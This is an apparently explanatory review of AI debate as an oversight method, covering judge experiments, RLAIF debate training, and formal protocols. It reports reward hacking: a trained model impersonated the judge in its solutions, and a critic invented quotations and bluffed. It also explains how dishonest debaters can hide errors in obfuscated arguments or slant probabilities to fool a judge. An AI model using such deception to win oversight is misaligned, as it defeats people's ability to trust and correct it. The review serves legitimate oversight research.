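The exact numbers are uncertain because language models did most of the reviewing. Elasky and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of a stronger model on only five debates, and the two agreed on all five. The process also independently found nine out of ten problems that users had reported publicly, which is more reassuring. Before changing a test, the researchers ran the benchmark's own solution against the new version and rejected the change if the solution failed. This sensible precaution can't detect a test that rejects other correct solutions.

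Faulty tests can make a judge's correct verdicts look like errors. In earlier experiments on the uncorrected tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that after a debate the judge accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. They traced the increase to unclear descriptions and faulty tests. If they are right, the judge was often correct to accept these programs, as with those that returned 10 days.

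Bad tests can also reward a critic for a true but misleading argument. A critic can predict that a correct program will fail a bad test, and the result will confirm the prediction. The participants therefore need to know whether they are debating if the program is correct or if it will pass the tests. Test results settle whether it passes, but they are only evidence about whether it is correct, so a debater should be able to challenge the tests when correctness is the question.

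### Debating code without running it

For their main experiment, Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with more reliable answer keys. They used 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to work out a rule from examples and produce an exact grid.

A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge with full access to the problem and the solution decided whether the solution was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an assigned side, so both could win. In this version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer and there was no critic.

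The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting every solution. They also reviewed a sample of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
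|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three of the five critic-judge pairs. In these, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge or slightly worse, and the judge often only summarised what the critic had written. Five pairs are too few to tell whether these two conditions explain the difference or whether the first three pairs contained more capable models.

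Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Replacing the critic with a second, independent consultant didn't help, so extra computing power alone does not explain the gain on programming problems.

The judge received only text, and the hidden tests were used only to score its verdicts afterwards. If the critic claimed that the program would fail on a particular input, the judge had to work through the code line by line to check. For the first pair in the table, the judge's instructions made this worse by requiring it to construct its own worked example and treat the proposer's defence as biased. The researchers looked at cases where the judge first agreed with both debaters that a solution was correct, but rejected it after hearing the full debate. The judge had often invented a failing input and made an arithmetic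 mistake while tracing the program. Running the program on that input would have exposed the mistake.

With simpler instructions, the judge did much better under consultancy and about the same under debate, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With the original instructions but a judge as large as the debaters, the advantage was 3.3 points. With both the simpler instructions and the larger judge, it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). A better judge could thus do much of the critic's work alone. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, however, the simpler instructions lowered scores in every format, partly because the model more often failed to give its verdict in the required form.

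### Training debaters against a judge that only reads

Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts supply the rewards for training another. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model finds ways to earn those rewards without doing the task well.

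One model played both Alice, who solved difficult competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times and was not trained during the experiment. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the comparison condition, Alice faced the same judge without Bob.

The researchers kept the correct answers out of these rewards. They used the answers to measure Alice's accuracy and to train a third version directly on correctness, as an approximate upper limit.

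| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads Alice's solution and Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, a gain of only two points. Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened later in training. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With Bob, both her accuracy and the judge's reliability held up for much longer. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability could be more useful to them than a slightly higher peak.

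Without an opponent, Alice learned to write comments in her solutions as if she were the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated Alice's steps. Strategies like this work when the verdict depends on the judge's reading rather than on a calculation that someone carries out. The impersonation disappeared when Bob took part, though Alice still sometimes skipped steps or declared a problem flawed.

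In early trials, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited his criticism to between 50 and 150 words and penalised him for going over. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. They contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics and found that Alice became more accurate while Bob learned to win with spurious criticism.

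When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob began to bluff. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the problem. A quote check like the one Khan and colleagues used would have caught the false quotations, but the judge had no such tool, and Bob often persuaded it. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy nearly to the level she had reached with the standard judge, even though both sides resorted to capital letters and bold type.

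Kenton and colleagues also tested how Bob did when his rewards came from the answer key. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones quite well, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on getting the judge to agree with the truth. Bob often seems to have known the right verdict but could not get the judge to accept it. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent. The 100 words allowed for argument may also have been too few. A short calculation run in front of the judge might have worked better, but nobody tried this.

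An answer key for mathematics checks the final number but not the reasoning. Elasky and colleagues left math problems out of their main experiment after trial debates in which the number or the reasoning was right without the other. In one debate, the critic confirmed that the arithmetic was sound and approved a wrong answer of 300, without questioning how the proposer had interpreted the problem. In another, the final number was correct, but the critic accepted the crucial step without any proof. Kenton and colleagues point out that when one debater finds a flaw in the other's reasoning, the judge still has to decide whether the final answer is right, and may need to solve the problem to do so.

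No published experiment seems to let debaters run code and show the judge the output. Such an experiment would not be hard to set up. The critic would name an input, a separate machine would run the proposer's program on it, and the judge would see what the program returned. The judge could see Alice's program fail on 49 without being able to follow its code, and could also see when a critic had invented a failure. For the task about the days in January, the judge would see that the program returned 10 but would still have to decide whether the right answer was 10 or 9.

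## A literature review broken into steps that can be checked

A literature review follows a procedure, as a program does, but some of its steps call for an expert's opinion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
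2. Keep only studies that (a) have no clear methodological flaws and (b) are randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results with a random effects model, which averages the studies while allowing the true effect to differ between them.
4. Use meta-regression to look for features of the studies that explain why their results differ.

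A language model could carry out this plan, but the researcher would have to check every step before trusting the answer. Debate reduces the checking to one step. Alice carries out the plan, writes down everything she does, and concludes that caffeine helps. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks that step, and Alice wins if it is right.

Suppose Alice's record has 3,000 entries, and in entry 1,412 she excludes a trial as clearly flawed. If Bob challenges this entry, the judge reads the description of the trial and decides whether the flaw is clear. The judge doesn't have to read the other 2,999 entries or know anything about caffeine.

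### Which steps need an opinion

| Step | What could answer a challenge | Where opinion remains |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The database, by repeating the search | Whether a borderline study is about "learning" |
| No clear flaws | A person | What counts as a flaw, and as a clear one |
| Randomised, final exam, six weeks | The text of the study | Whether, say, a final essay counts as an exam |
| Random effects model | A program | Little, once the plan names the exact method |
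| Meta-regression | A program | Which features to test |

Anyone can repeat the search and get the same result, but only if the plan names the database, the search terms and the date. The plan also needs to define precisely which flaws exclude a trial. If it excluded every trial that lost more than 20% of its students, the judge could settle a challenge by looking up two numbers. Someone would still have to choose the 20% cutoff, but they would do so publicly and before the debate.

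### The program and the oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent the plan as a program M with input x, which here is the existing literature. Whenever M reaches a question it cannot answer by following its own instructions, it queries an oracle O, which returns yes or no. The result of the whole procedure, written M^O(x), is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The proofs hold whether O is a person, a search engine, a sensor or other software.

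Alice argues that M^O(x) = 1, and Bob that it is 0. A debate protocol has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** If the answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** If the answer is no, Alice wins with probability at most s, whatever she does, as long as Bob is honest.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, while the honest one is limited to little more than is needed to run M. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as a precise version of the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

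For an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol provably achieves c = 1 and s = 0. If M takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the judge asks the oracle at most one question. The proof works like the tally of covered coins. Every challenge to an honest record fails. A record that ends in a false "yes" must contain an entry that doesn't follow from the entries it relies on, and Bob can find that entry by running M himself.

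The number of questions doesn't grow with T because the judge can check an entry on its own. Entry 1,412 depends on the plan, the trial's description and the oracle's answer, and a longer review doesn't change any of these. Only the entry's number gets longer, from 12 binary digits in a record of 3,000 entries to 22 in a record of 3 million. If the judge has to read everything the debaters write, the debaters can halve the record, as in the prime-counting game, and the judge still asks the oracle only one question.

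If Alice misfiles a single trial and Bob notices, she loses, even if the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion. The guarantee also requires that Bob can find the false step, which he may not be able to do if the steps are too difficult for the debaters.

### What the debate converges to

Under these rules, if both debaters play perfectly, the verdict is M^O(x). It no longer depends on the judge's view of caffeine, but it still depends on the judge's view of flaws if the judge serves as the oracle.

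Suppose four equally large trials meet all the other criteria. In trials A and B, caffeine raised exam scores by 6 and 5 points, but the students knew whether they were drinking regular or decaffeinated coffee. In trials C and D, the students didn't know, and the effects were 0 and −1 points. Under the plan, caffeine counts as helping if the average gain is above one point.

| What answers "Does this trial have a clear flaw?" | Trials kept | Average effect | Verdict |
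|---|---|---|---|
| A lenient reviewer | A, B, C, D | +2.5 | Caffeine helps |
| A strict reviewer | C, D | −0.5 | It doesn't |
| A record of whether the students knew | C, D | −0.5 | It doesn't |

Both reviewers execute the plan faithfully, but debate would converge to opposite answers depending on the reviewer. With the record as the oracle, the verdict no longer depends on who the reviewer is. If the record showed that the students in A and B had not known what they were drinking, the verdict would change to "caffeine helps". A design that uses the record therefore passes both halves of the test for dependence on the judge and on the world, at least for this step.

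The record isn't a better oracle than a reviewer in every respect. It may be inaccurate, and it can't reveal a flaw that nobody thought to ask about, such as an exam that most students had seen before, which a reviewer might notice. Replacing a person with an instrument makes the answer more repeatable, but its accuracy depends on how well what the instrument measures matches the original question.

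People also still have to choose M. A researcher who cares about long-term memory would want a different exam, and no oracle can show that the plan should have measured something else.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a researcher who asks Alice to produce the plan herself. She then has to justify each part of it, and M becomes an instruction to check that every part is clearly correct and then carry out the plan. This saves the researcher some work but changes the question, because Alice now wins if any plan that people would accept leads to "yes". One acceptable plan might keep trials in which students knew what they were drinking, and another might exclude them. Alice could then win a debate for "caffeine helps" with the first plan, while another debater could win one for "caffeine doesn't help" with the second. A researcher who wants a single answer has to fix the plan before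 seeing where it leads, or at least require Alice to defend her plan against the alternatives.

The oracle also has a smaller role after training. During training, people answer the questions that the debaters dispute. When someone later uses the trained system, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the debaters run the protocol without human feedback, and the user trusts Alice's answer if Bob doesn't object. The answer then depends on how well the debaters learned to predict the oracle. This may be good enough for opinions about study design, which change slowly, but it would be a poor substitute for reading a thermometer again, which is easy to do.

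### When the same question gets different answers

Ten reviewers may disagree about whether a flaw is clear, and a sensor may give slightly different readings a second apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also study oracles whose answers are random. They model human judgement as picking a person at random and recording that person's answer, and they include "responses from nature" such as observations. Each question gets a yes with some probability p. The program's conclusion varies too, so they require it to be 1 more than two thirds of the time if the true answer is yes, and less than one third of the time if it is no.

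Alice can no longer write down the correct answer to each question, because there isn't one. She states a probability instead, and the debate goes through the program one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is a yes. For instance, she may say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in this trial.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without knowing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
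3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the entry is a yes. Here 0.33 is below 0.75, so the review excludes the trial.
4. Bob may stop the debate and challenge the probability. The judge then puts the question to the oracle many times, and Alice loses if the share of yes answers is too far from what she stated.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict.

Adding the two numbers prevents either debater from steering the outcome alone, because the sum is random as long as one of the numbers is.

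Alice can still cheat by misstating many probabilities slightly, each by too little for the judge to detect. How much she gains depends on the program, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit how much a small change in the oracle may change the conclusion. A program is K-Lipschitz if, for every other oracle O′,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

where z ranges over the possible questions. If K is 2 and no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than two points.

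Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two ways to summarise a survey. Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to answer "no", and an error gives each of them a 0.1% chance of answering "yes". The expected share of yes answers rises only from 0 to 0.1%, but the probability that an odd number of people answer "yes" rises from 0 to 43%. K is about 1 if the program reports the answer of one person chosen at random, and about 1,000 if it reports whether the number of yes answers is odd.

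The condition also excludes a more practical kind of program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce their work with the example of a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. The obvious program asks people about each passage and approves the contract only if all of them pass. If the contract has 1,000 passages and each one's chance of passing falls from 100% to 99.9%, the contract's chance of approval falls from 100% to 37%, so K is again around 1,000. The protocol for oracles with fixed answers handles such a contract easily, but the one for random answers would save nothing.

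For K-Lipschitz programs, the protocol provably achieves c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, and the number of oracle queries grows with K² but still doesn't depend on T. A 60% chance of the right verdict is low, but repeating the debate around 70 times and taking the majority verdict would raise it to 95%. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a version of the proof that a computer has checked line by line, although it counts only oracle queries as time and leaves out how much memory the debaters and judge need.

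A related condition may remove the need for an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate presupposes two equally capable systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They study programs whose conclusion stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The judge can then spot-check Alice's answers. If ε is 5% and more than 5% of them are wrong, 59 random checks will find at least one wrong answer with 95% probability. If fewer are wrong, her conclusion is correct anyway. The full protocol also requires Alice to commit to all her answers in advance, because later questions can depend on earlier answers.

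The caffeine review might meet this condition if it included hundreds of trials of similar size. The contract wouldn't, because one bad passage decides the outcome, so an opponent who can point to that passage is much more useful than random checks.

### How many answers the judge needs

The judge needs a constant number of answers for any given K, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues set that constant very high. They define d as 150K, rounded up, and have the judge collect

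r = 192 d² log 100

answers to the disputed question. They don't state the base of the logarithm, but their proof uses it to cancel a power of e, so it is the natural logarithm, and log 100 is about 4.605. For K = 1, d is 150 and

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

With base 2 it would be 28.7 million.

| K | d | Error at which Alice loses, in percentage points | Answers the judge collects |
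|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 1.67 | 199,000 |
| 1 | 150 | 0.17 | 19.9 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 0.017 | 2.0 billion |

The numbers are so high because the judge has to measure a probability very precisely. With K = 1, Alice loses if her figure differs from the judge's by 1/(4d), or 1/600. If she says that 75% of people see a clear flaw and the judge finds 74.8%, she loses. The required number of answers grows with the square of the precision, so a tolerance ten times as wide would need a hundredth as many. But a wide tolerance would let Alice shift every probability in her favour, and the proof requires the combined effect on the conclusion to stay below 1/150.

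The figure of 19.9 million answers per dispute is not exact, because it depends on the constants used. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 3.3 million for the same precision and the same 2% risk of a bad sample. The computer-checked proof also uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend trusting over the paper's. But measuring a share to within a fraction of a percentage point takes a very large sample under any method.

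For a review of ordinary size, settling one dispute this way takes more human answers than doing the whole review. A researcher who carried out all 3,000 steps and asked one person at each would need at most 3,000 answers, and would be right more than two thirds of the time. With the published constants and K = 1, settling a dispute takes fewer oracle questions than running the whole program only if the program asks more than about 20 million. However, the judge collects these answers only when Bob raises a challenge, and an honest Bob rarely challenges an accurate Alice.

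The debaters have even more to do, since at each step the honest debater estimates the probability from 192 d² log(100T) samples, or about 54 million for K = 1 and 3,000 steps. The samples are the debater's own predictions of what people would say, so they use computing power rather than anyone's time. A language model might state the probability directly, but its answer would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point.

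Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even this narrow tolerance lets Alice slant every probability by up to 1/(16d), or 0.04 percentage points for K = 1, and still win about as often as before. They propose letting Bob also challenge the average error over the last N steps, with a tolerance that shrinks in proportion to √N. This catches a steady slant but gives the judge more to check.

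A simpler remedy is to rewrite the plan so that the answers hardly vary. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. If 90% of reviewers would find a flaw clear, the majority of a panel of 15 will disagree with them only about once in 30,000 times. The judge can then use the protocol for fixed answers and settle a dispute with 15 opinions instead of 20 million.

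The panel fails when reviewers are almost evenly divided, and Bob can choose which step to challenge. If just one trial among hundreds divides reviewers 51 to 49, he can challenge it and have nearly an even chance of beating an honest Alice. The protocol with probabilities doesn't have this weakness, because Alice can say 51%. A plan that uses panels would need a rule for close votes, such as running the review both with and without the disputed trial.

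### Experiments as questions to the oracle

In this model, an experiment is a question whose answer comes from observation and may be wrong because of noise. Suppose the published trials are too poor to settle the caffeine question, so the plan includes a new one. The trial assigns 100 students to caffeine and 100 to a placebo, and returns "yes" if the caffeine group's average exam score is at least 0.1 standard deviations higher than the placebo group's. It returns "yes" about 76% of the time if the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, and about 24% of the time if caffeine has no effect.

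One trial is therefore weak evidence, but the majority of nine such trials would be right about 96% of the time in either case. Nine trials require 1,800 students, which is expensive but possible. The general protocol could need far more trials, because a dispute over Alice's exact probability could require the judge to tell 76% from 75.8%, whereas here the judge only has to tell 76% from 24%.

The oracle's speed determines whether the general protocol is practical. With some illustrative response times, collecting 19.9 million answers one after another would take:

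| Oracle | Time per answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| A program | 1 millisecond | 5.5 hours |
| A sensor | 1 second | 230 days |
| A person | 1 minute | 38 years |
| A six-week trial | 6 weeks | 2.3 million years |

People can work and trials can run in parallel, which saves time but not money. At 25 cents per answer, 19.9 million opinions would cost about $5 million, and training would involve many debates. A physical experiment seems affordable only if it settles a question by a wide margin or if its result applies to many debates.

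Replication also removes only random error. If a thermometer reads half a degree too high, the average of 20 million readings will be very precise but still half a degree too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the answers are independent draws from the oracle, and their guarantee concerns the oracle's average answer. In a conference talk, they list systematic human bias as future work, because debaters may exploit questions that people consistently get wrong. A laboratory can often find an instrument's bias by comparing it with an instrument of a different design, but a bias that most people share is harder to find.

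The model's assumption about the debaters is also harder to satisfy for experiments than for opinions. Both debaters can consult O, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret as the ability to predict human judgements accurately. Language models learn a lot about human opinion from their training data, but nobody knows the outcome of a trial that hasn't been run. If Alice can't predict it, she may lose even if she is honest. The protocol can check whether a debater has reported known results correctly, but it doesn't specify how the debaters should behave when neither knows the result. The researchers list several open problems, including whether the guarantee would still hold if the debaters knew the oracle only approximately.

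No published protocol seems to have debaters commission experiments, by proposing a measurement, agreeing on what each result would mean, and waiting for the outcome. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model does run one experiment after the arguments, but the model assumes that it takes no resources or time. An invented debate in the conference talk by Brown-Cohen and colleagues comes closer. One debater claims to be able to reverse the one-way function that Bitcoin relies on. The other predicts that the method will either fail to finish within an hour or fail on at least one of a list of inputs. The first debater supplies the code, somebody runs it, and it doesn't work. Neither debater could reinterpret the result, because both had committed to their positions before the test.

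A rule for commissioning slower experiments would also have to specify who pays. If experiments were free to the debaters, a losing debater could keep requesting six-week trials to delay the verdict. A fixed budget for each debater would give them a reason to look for the cheapest measurement on which their predictions differ.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a learner that has to choose the better of two opaque models by comparing them with a ground truth that takes a lot of resources to consult. The paper proves that, with help from two competing advisers, one of whom is honest, the learner can consult the ground truth just once and choose a model whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, where ε can be as small as the learner likes. With only one adviser, a learner would have to consult the ground truth at almost every point to do as well.

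If the two models predicted exam scores from caffeine intake, this would mean checking a single student. But the ground truth in this result is a function, which always gives the same answer for the same input. A student's exam score also depends on sleep, luck and which questions come up.

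## Arguments that rest on many smaller claims

In the caffeine review, Bob can find Alice's mistake by redoing her steps. In other arguments, he may be sure that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Even a perfect oracle can't help him then, because he doesn't know what to ask it.

### A false step that nobody can find

The human debaters at OpenAI ran into this problem while arguing about short, tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call this an obfuscated argument and say they could not solve the problem.

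Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, an enormous number that is not prime. A computer can establish this quickly, but finding the number's factors is far harder. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and splits her claim into two, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of the two is false. In the prime-counting game, Bob could count the primes in each half and challenge whichever claim was wrong. Here he would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which half to challenge. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again, and the debate will almost certainly end on a small range that contains no factor.

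Bob can only reply that one of Alice's steps must be wrong. Alice can say the same about Bob's proof that the number isn't prime, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, since Bob might be able to convince the judge that factoring is unusually hard. But they also describe a general way to defend a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, preferably one an honest debater might also use. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F.

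| Alice's smaller claim | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | true | false |
| If A, then F | false | true |

Alice defends a false claim F with two claims, A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, because in logic "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false, and Bob can't tell which one it is. Alice then defends each claim in the same way with new statements, which gives four claims, then eight. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and only one of them is false.

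As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments often looked similar to the obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims when less than half of its tree was complete. The largest gap between the two debaters' probabilities for a leaf claim, one that isn't broken down further, was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim. If an argument needs 60 independent claims to be true, a judge who is 99% sure of each should be about 55% sure of the conclusion, while a judge who is 96% sure of each should be only about 9% sure.

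Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that only many errors would make it wrong. They believe many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert may be rightly confident from long experience but unable to write out reasons that a layperson could check.

### What cross-examination fixed

Earlier, Barnes and colleagues had used cross-examination against debaters who know where the flaw in their argument is and move it when it is challenged. In the iceberg debate, an earlier copy of Alice would have to say whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and Bob could then attack whichever step her answer makes false. Bob may ask around ten copies and choose which answer to show the judge, so Alice will contradict herself if her answers vary.

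People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed a version for teams of two. A teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the same question as the original debater. The opposing team wins if it correctly guesses which answer came from the teammate, which should be easy if the original debater has changed the statement's meaning to suit the argument.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long even to check. But this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false step. Cross-examination catches a debater who gives inconsistent answers, but if Alice makes an obfuscated argument, every copy of her can give the same answer about every step, because she doesn't know where the error is either.

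Barnes and Christiano expect that, with realistic debaters, we could trust only conclusions whose supporting argument the debaters could write out in full. A model trained to imitate a human checker could then read the whole argument, so there would be little need for a debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

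1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a yes or a no. Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely each combination of true and false is.
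4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each smaller claim as true or false, and the combining rule turns the marks into a verdict v on the larger claim, where v is 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5 for that claim.
6. At the last level, the judge answers the leaf question, and this answer replaces the random verdict.

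At each level, Alice receives

w · s · (v − p)

and Bob receives the negative of this. Here p is the probability that Bob gave the larger claim before Alice split it, and s is +1 if she called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. The weight w grows at each level and is largest where the judge answers.

These rewards penalize Bob for giving inconsistent probabilities. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 20%, but his probabilities for the smaller claims imply 80%. If Alice said "too low", she gains 0.6w on average.

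Suppose Alice's argument needs ten steps to be true, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be it. On his account, the conclusion is certainly false and each step has a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick a step and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she says "too low" and the judge checks that step, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to name the false step, and he would have failed nine times out of ten.

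The same estimates can harm an honest Alice. If all ten steps are true, a dishonest Bob can still claim that one of them is false. His probability for each step is then off by only ten points, although his probability for the conclusion is completely wrong. If each step rests on ten further steps, he can do the same again and be off by only one point for each of those, so he can defeat a true conclusion with very little penalty.

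To prevent this, the protocol needs arguments that are not too sensitive to errors in the smaller answers. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, however the errors are related. For an argument that needs all ten steps, ρ is 10. The paper contrasts this with the question of whether most studies find a drug effective, where ρ is 4 if two thirds of them do.

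An honest Alice needs only one stable way to argue for her answer. If she can't find one, she loses on average even though she is right. Instability doesn't help a false argument, because Bob can still defeat it. Debate therefore needs stable arguments to produce useful answers, but not to protect against false ones.

The paper proves this on average over a collection of questions, at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob chooses his best reply. If Alice knows the answers to her smaller claims and her arguments are stable, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at any approximate equilibrium. But the theorem requires each condition to hold on all but at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 1%, Alice would be right on more than 95% of questions, but each condition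 could fail on only about one question in 25,600.

The theorem also requires a lot of Bob. The bound on his computation grows with 8^q, where q is the number of smaller claims per split, because he has to assign a probability to every combination. This factor is about a billion for ten claims and around 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the paper assumes that q stays small. The proof also uses the true answers to construct Bob's strategy. This shows that a good enough strategy exists, but training would have to find one without those answers.

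The main theorem in the 2025 version had an error because that version defined stability with conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

### A majority of 99 papers

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob only needs to understand how much the conclusion depends on each smaller claim, and doesn't need to estimate any probabilities.

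1. Alice answers the question, splits it into smaller claims and says which are true. She loses immediately if the combining rule doesn't lead from these answers to her conclusion.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the conclusion. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one smaller claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that claim.
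4. After the last level, the oracle answers the leaf question. Alice wins if it agrees with her.

In the example, the modelling assumption stands only if at least 50 of 99 papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do, but the assumption lacks a majority. Then at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Checking one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding an error. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error can overturn the conclusion, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

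| Papers said to support the claim | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance that one check finds an error | Papers to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 10 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 14 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 48 |

Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity to extend this reasoning to every combining rule. Call a set of smaller claims critical if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. Bob gives each claim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, making the total weight as small as possible while the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. This minimum total is the sensitivity ρ. It equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate when Alice's answers are correct.

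Bob then picks claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a critical set, so he picks one with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets weight 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 papers, each gets weight 1, so ρ is 50.

The method also works when some evidence counts for more than the rest. Suppose one large trial has 20 votes, 80 small trials have one each, and a claim needs more than 50 votes. Alice says that the large trial and 46 of the small ones support the claim, for a total of 66. For the claim to fail, she would have to be wrong about either the large trial or at least 16 of the small ones. Bob gives the large trial a weight of 1 and each supporting small one 1/16, so ρ is 3.875. He checks the large trial 26% of the time and each of the 46 small ones 1.6% of the time.

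Errors become harder to find as the argument gets deeper. Suppose that each of the 99 smaller claims depends on a majority of 99 others, and each of those on 99 more. If Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of staying on a false claim at each level, he reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. A dishonest Alice could therefore survive most single runs, so Bob has to repeat the debate many times. He needs to catch her only once to win, because an honest Alice is never caught.

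| Support claimed at each level | Chance of catching a false answer in one run | Runs for a 95% chance | Time at one minute per leaf question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | at least 1 in 4³ = 64 | 191 | 3 hours |
| 50 of 99 | at least 1 in 50³ = 125,000 | about 374,000 | 260 days |

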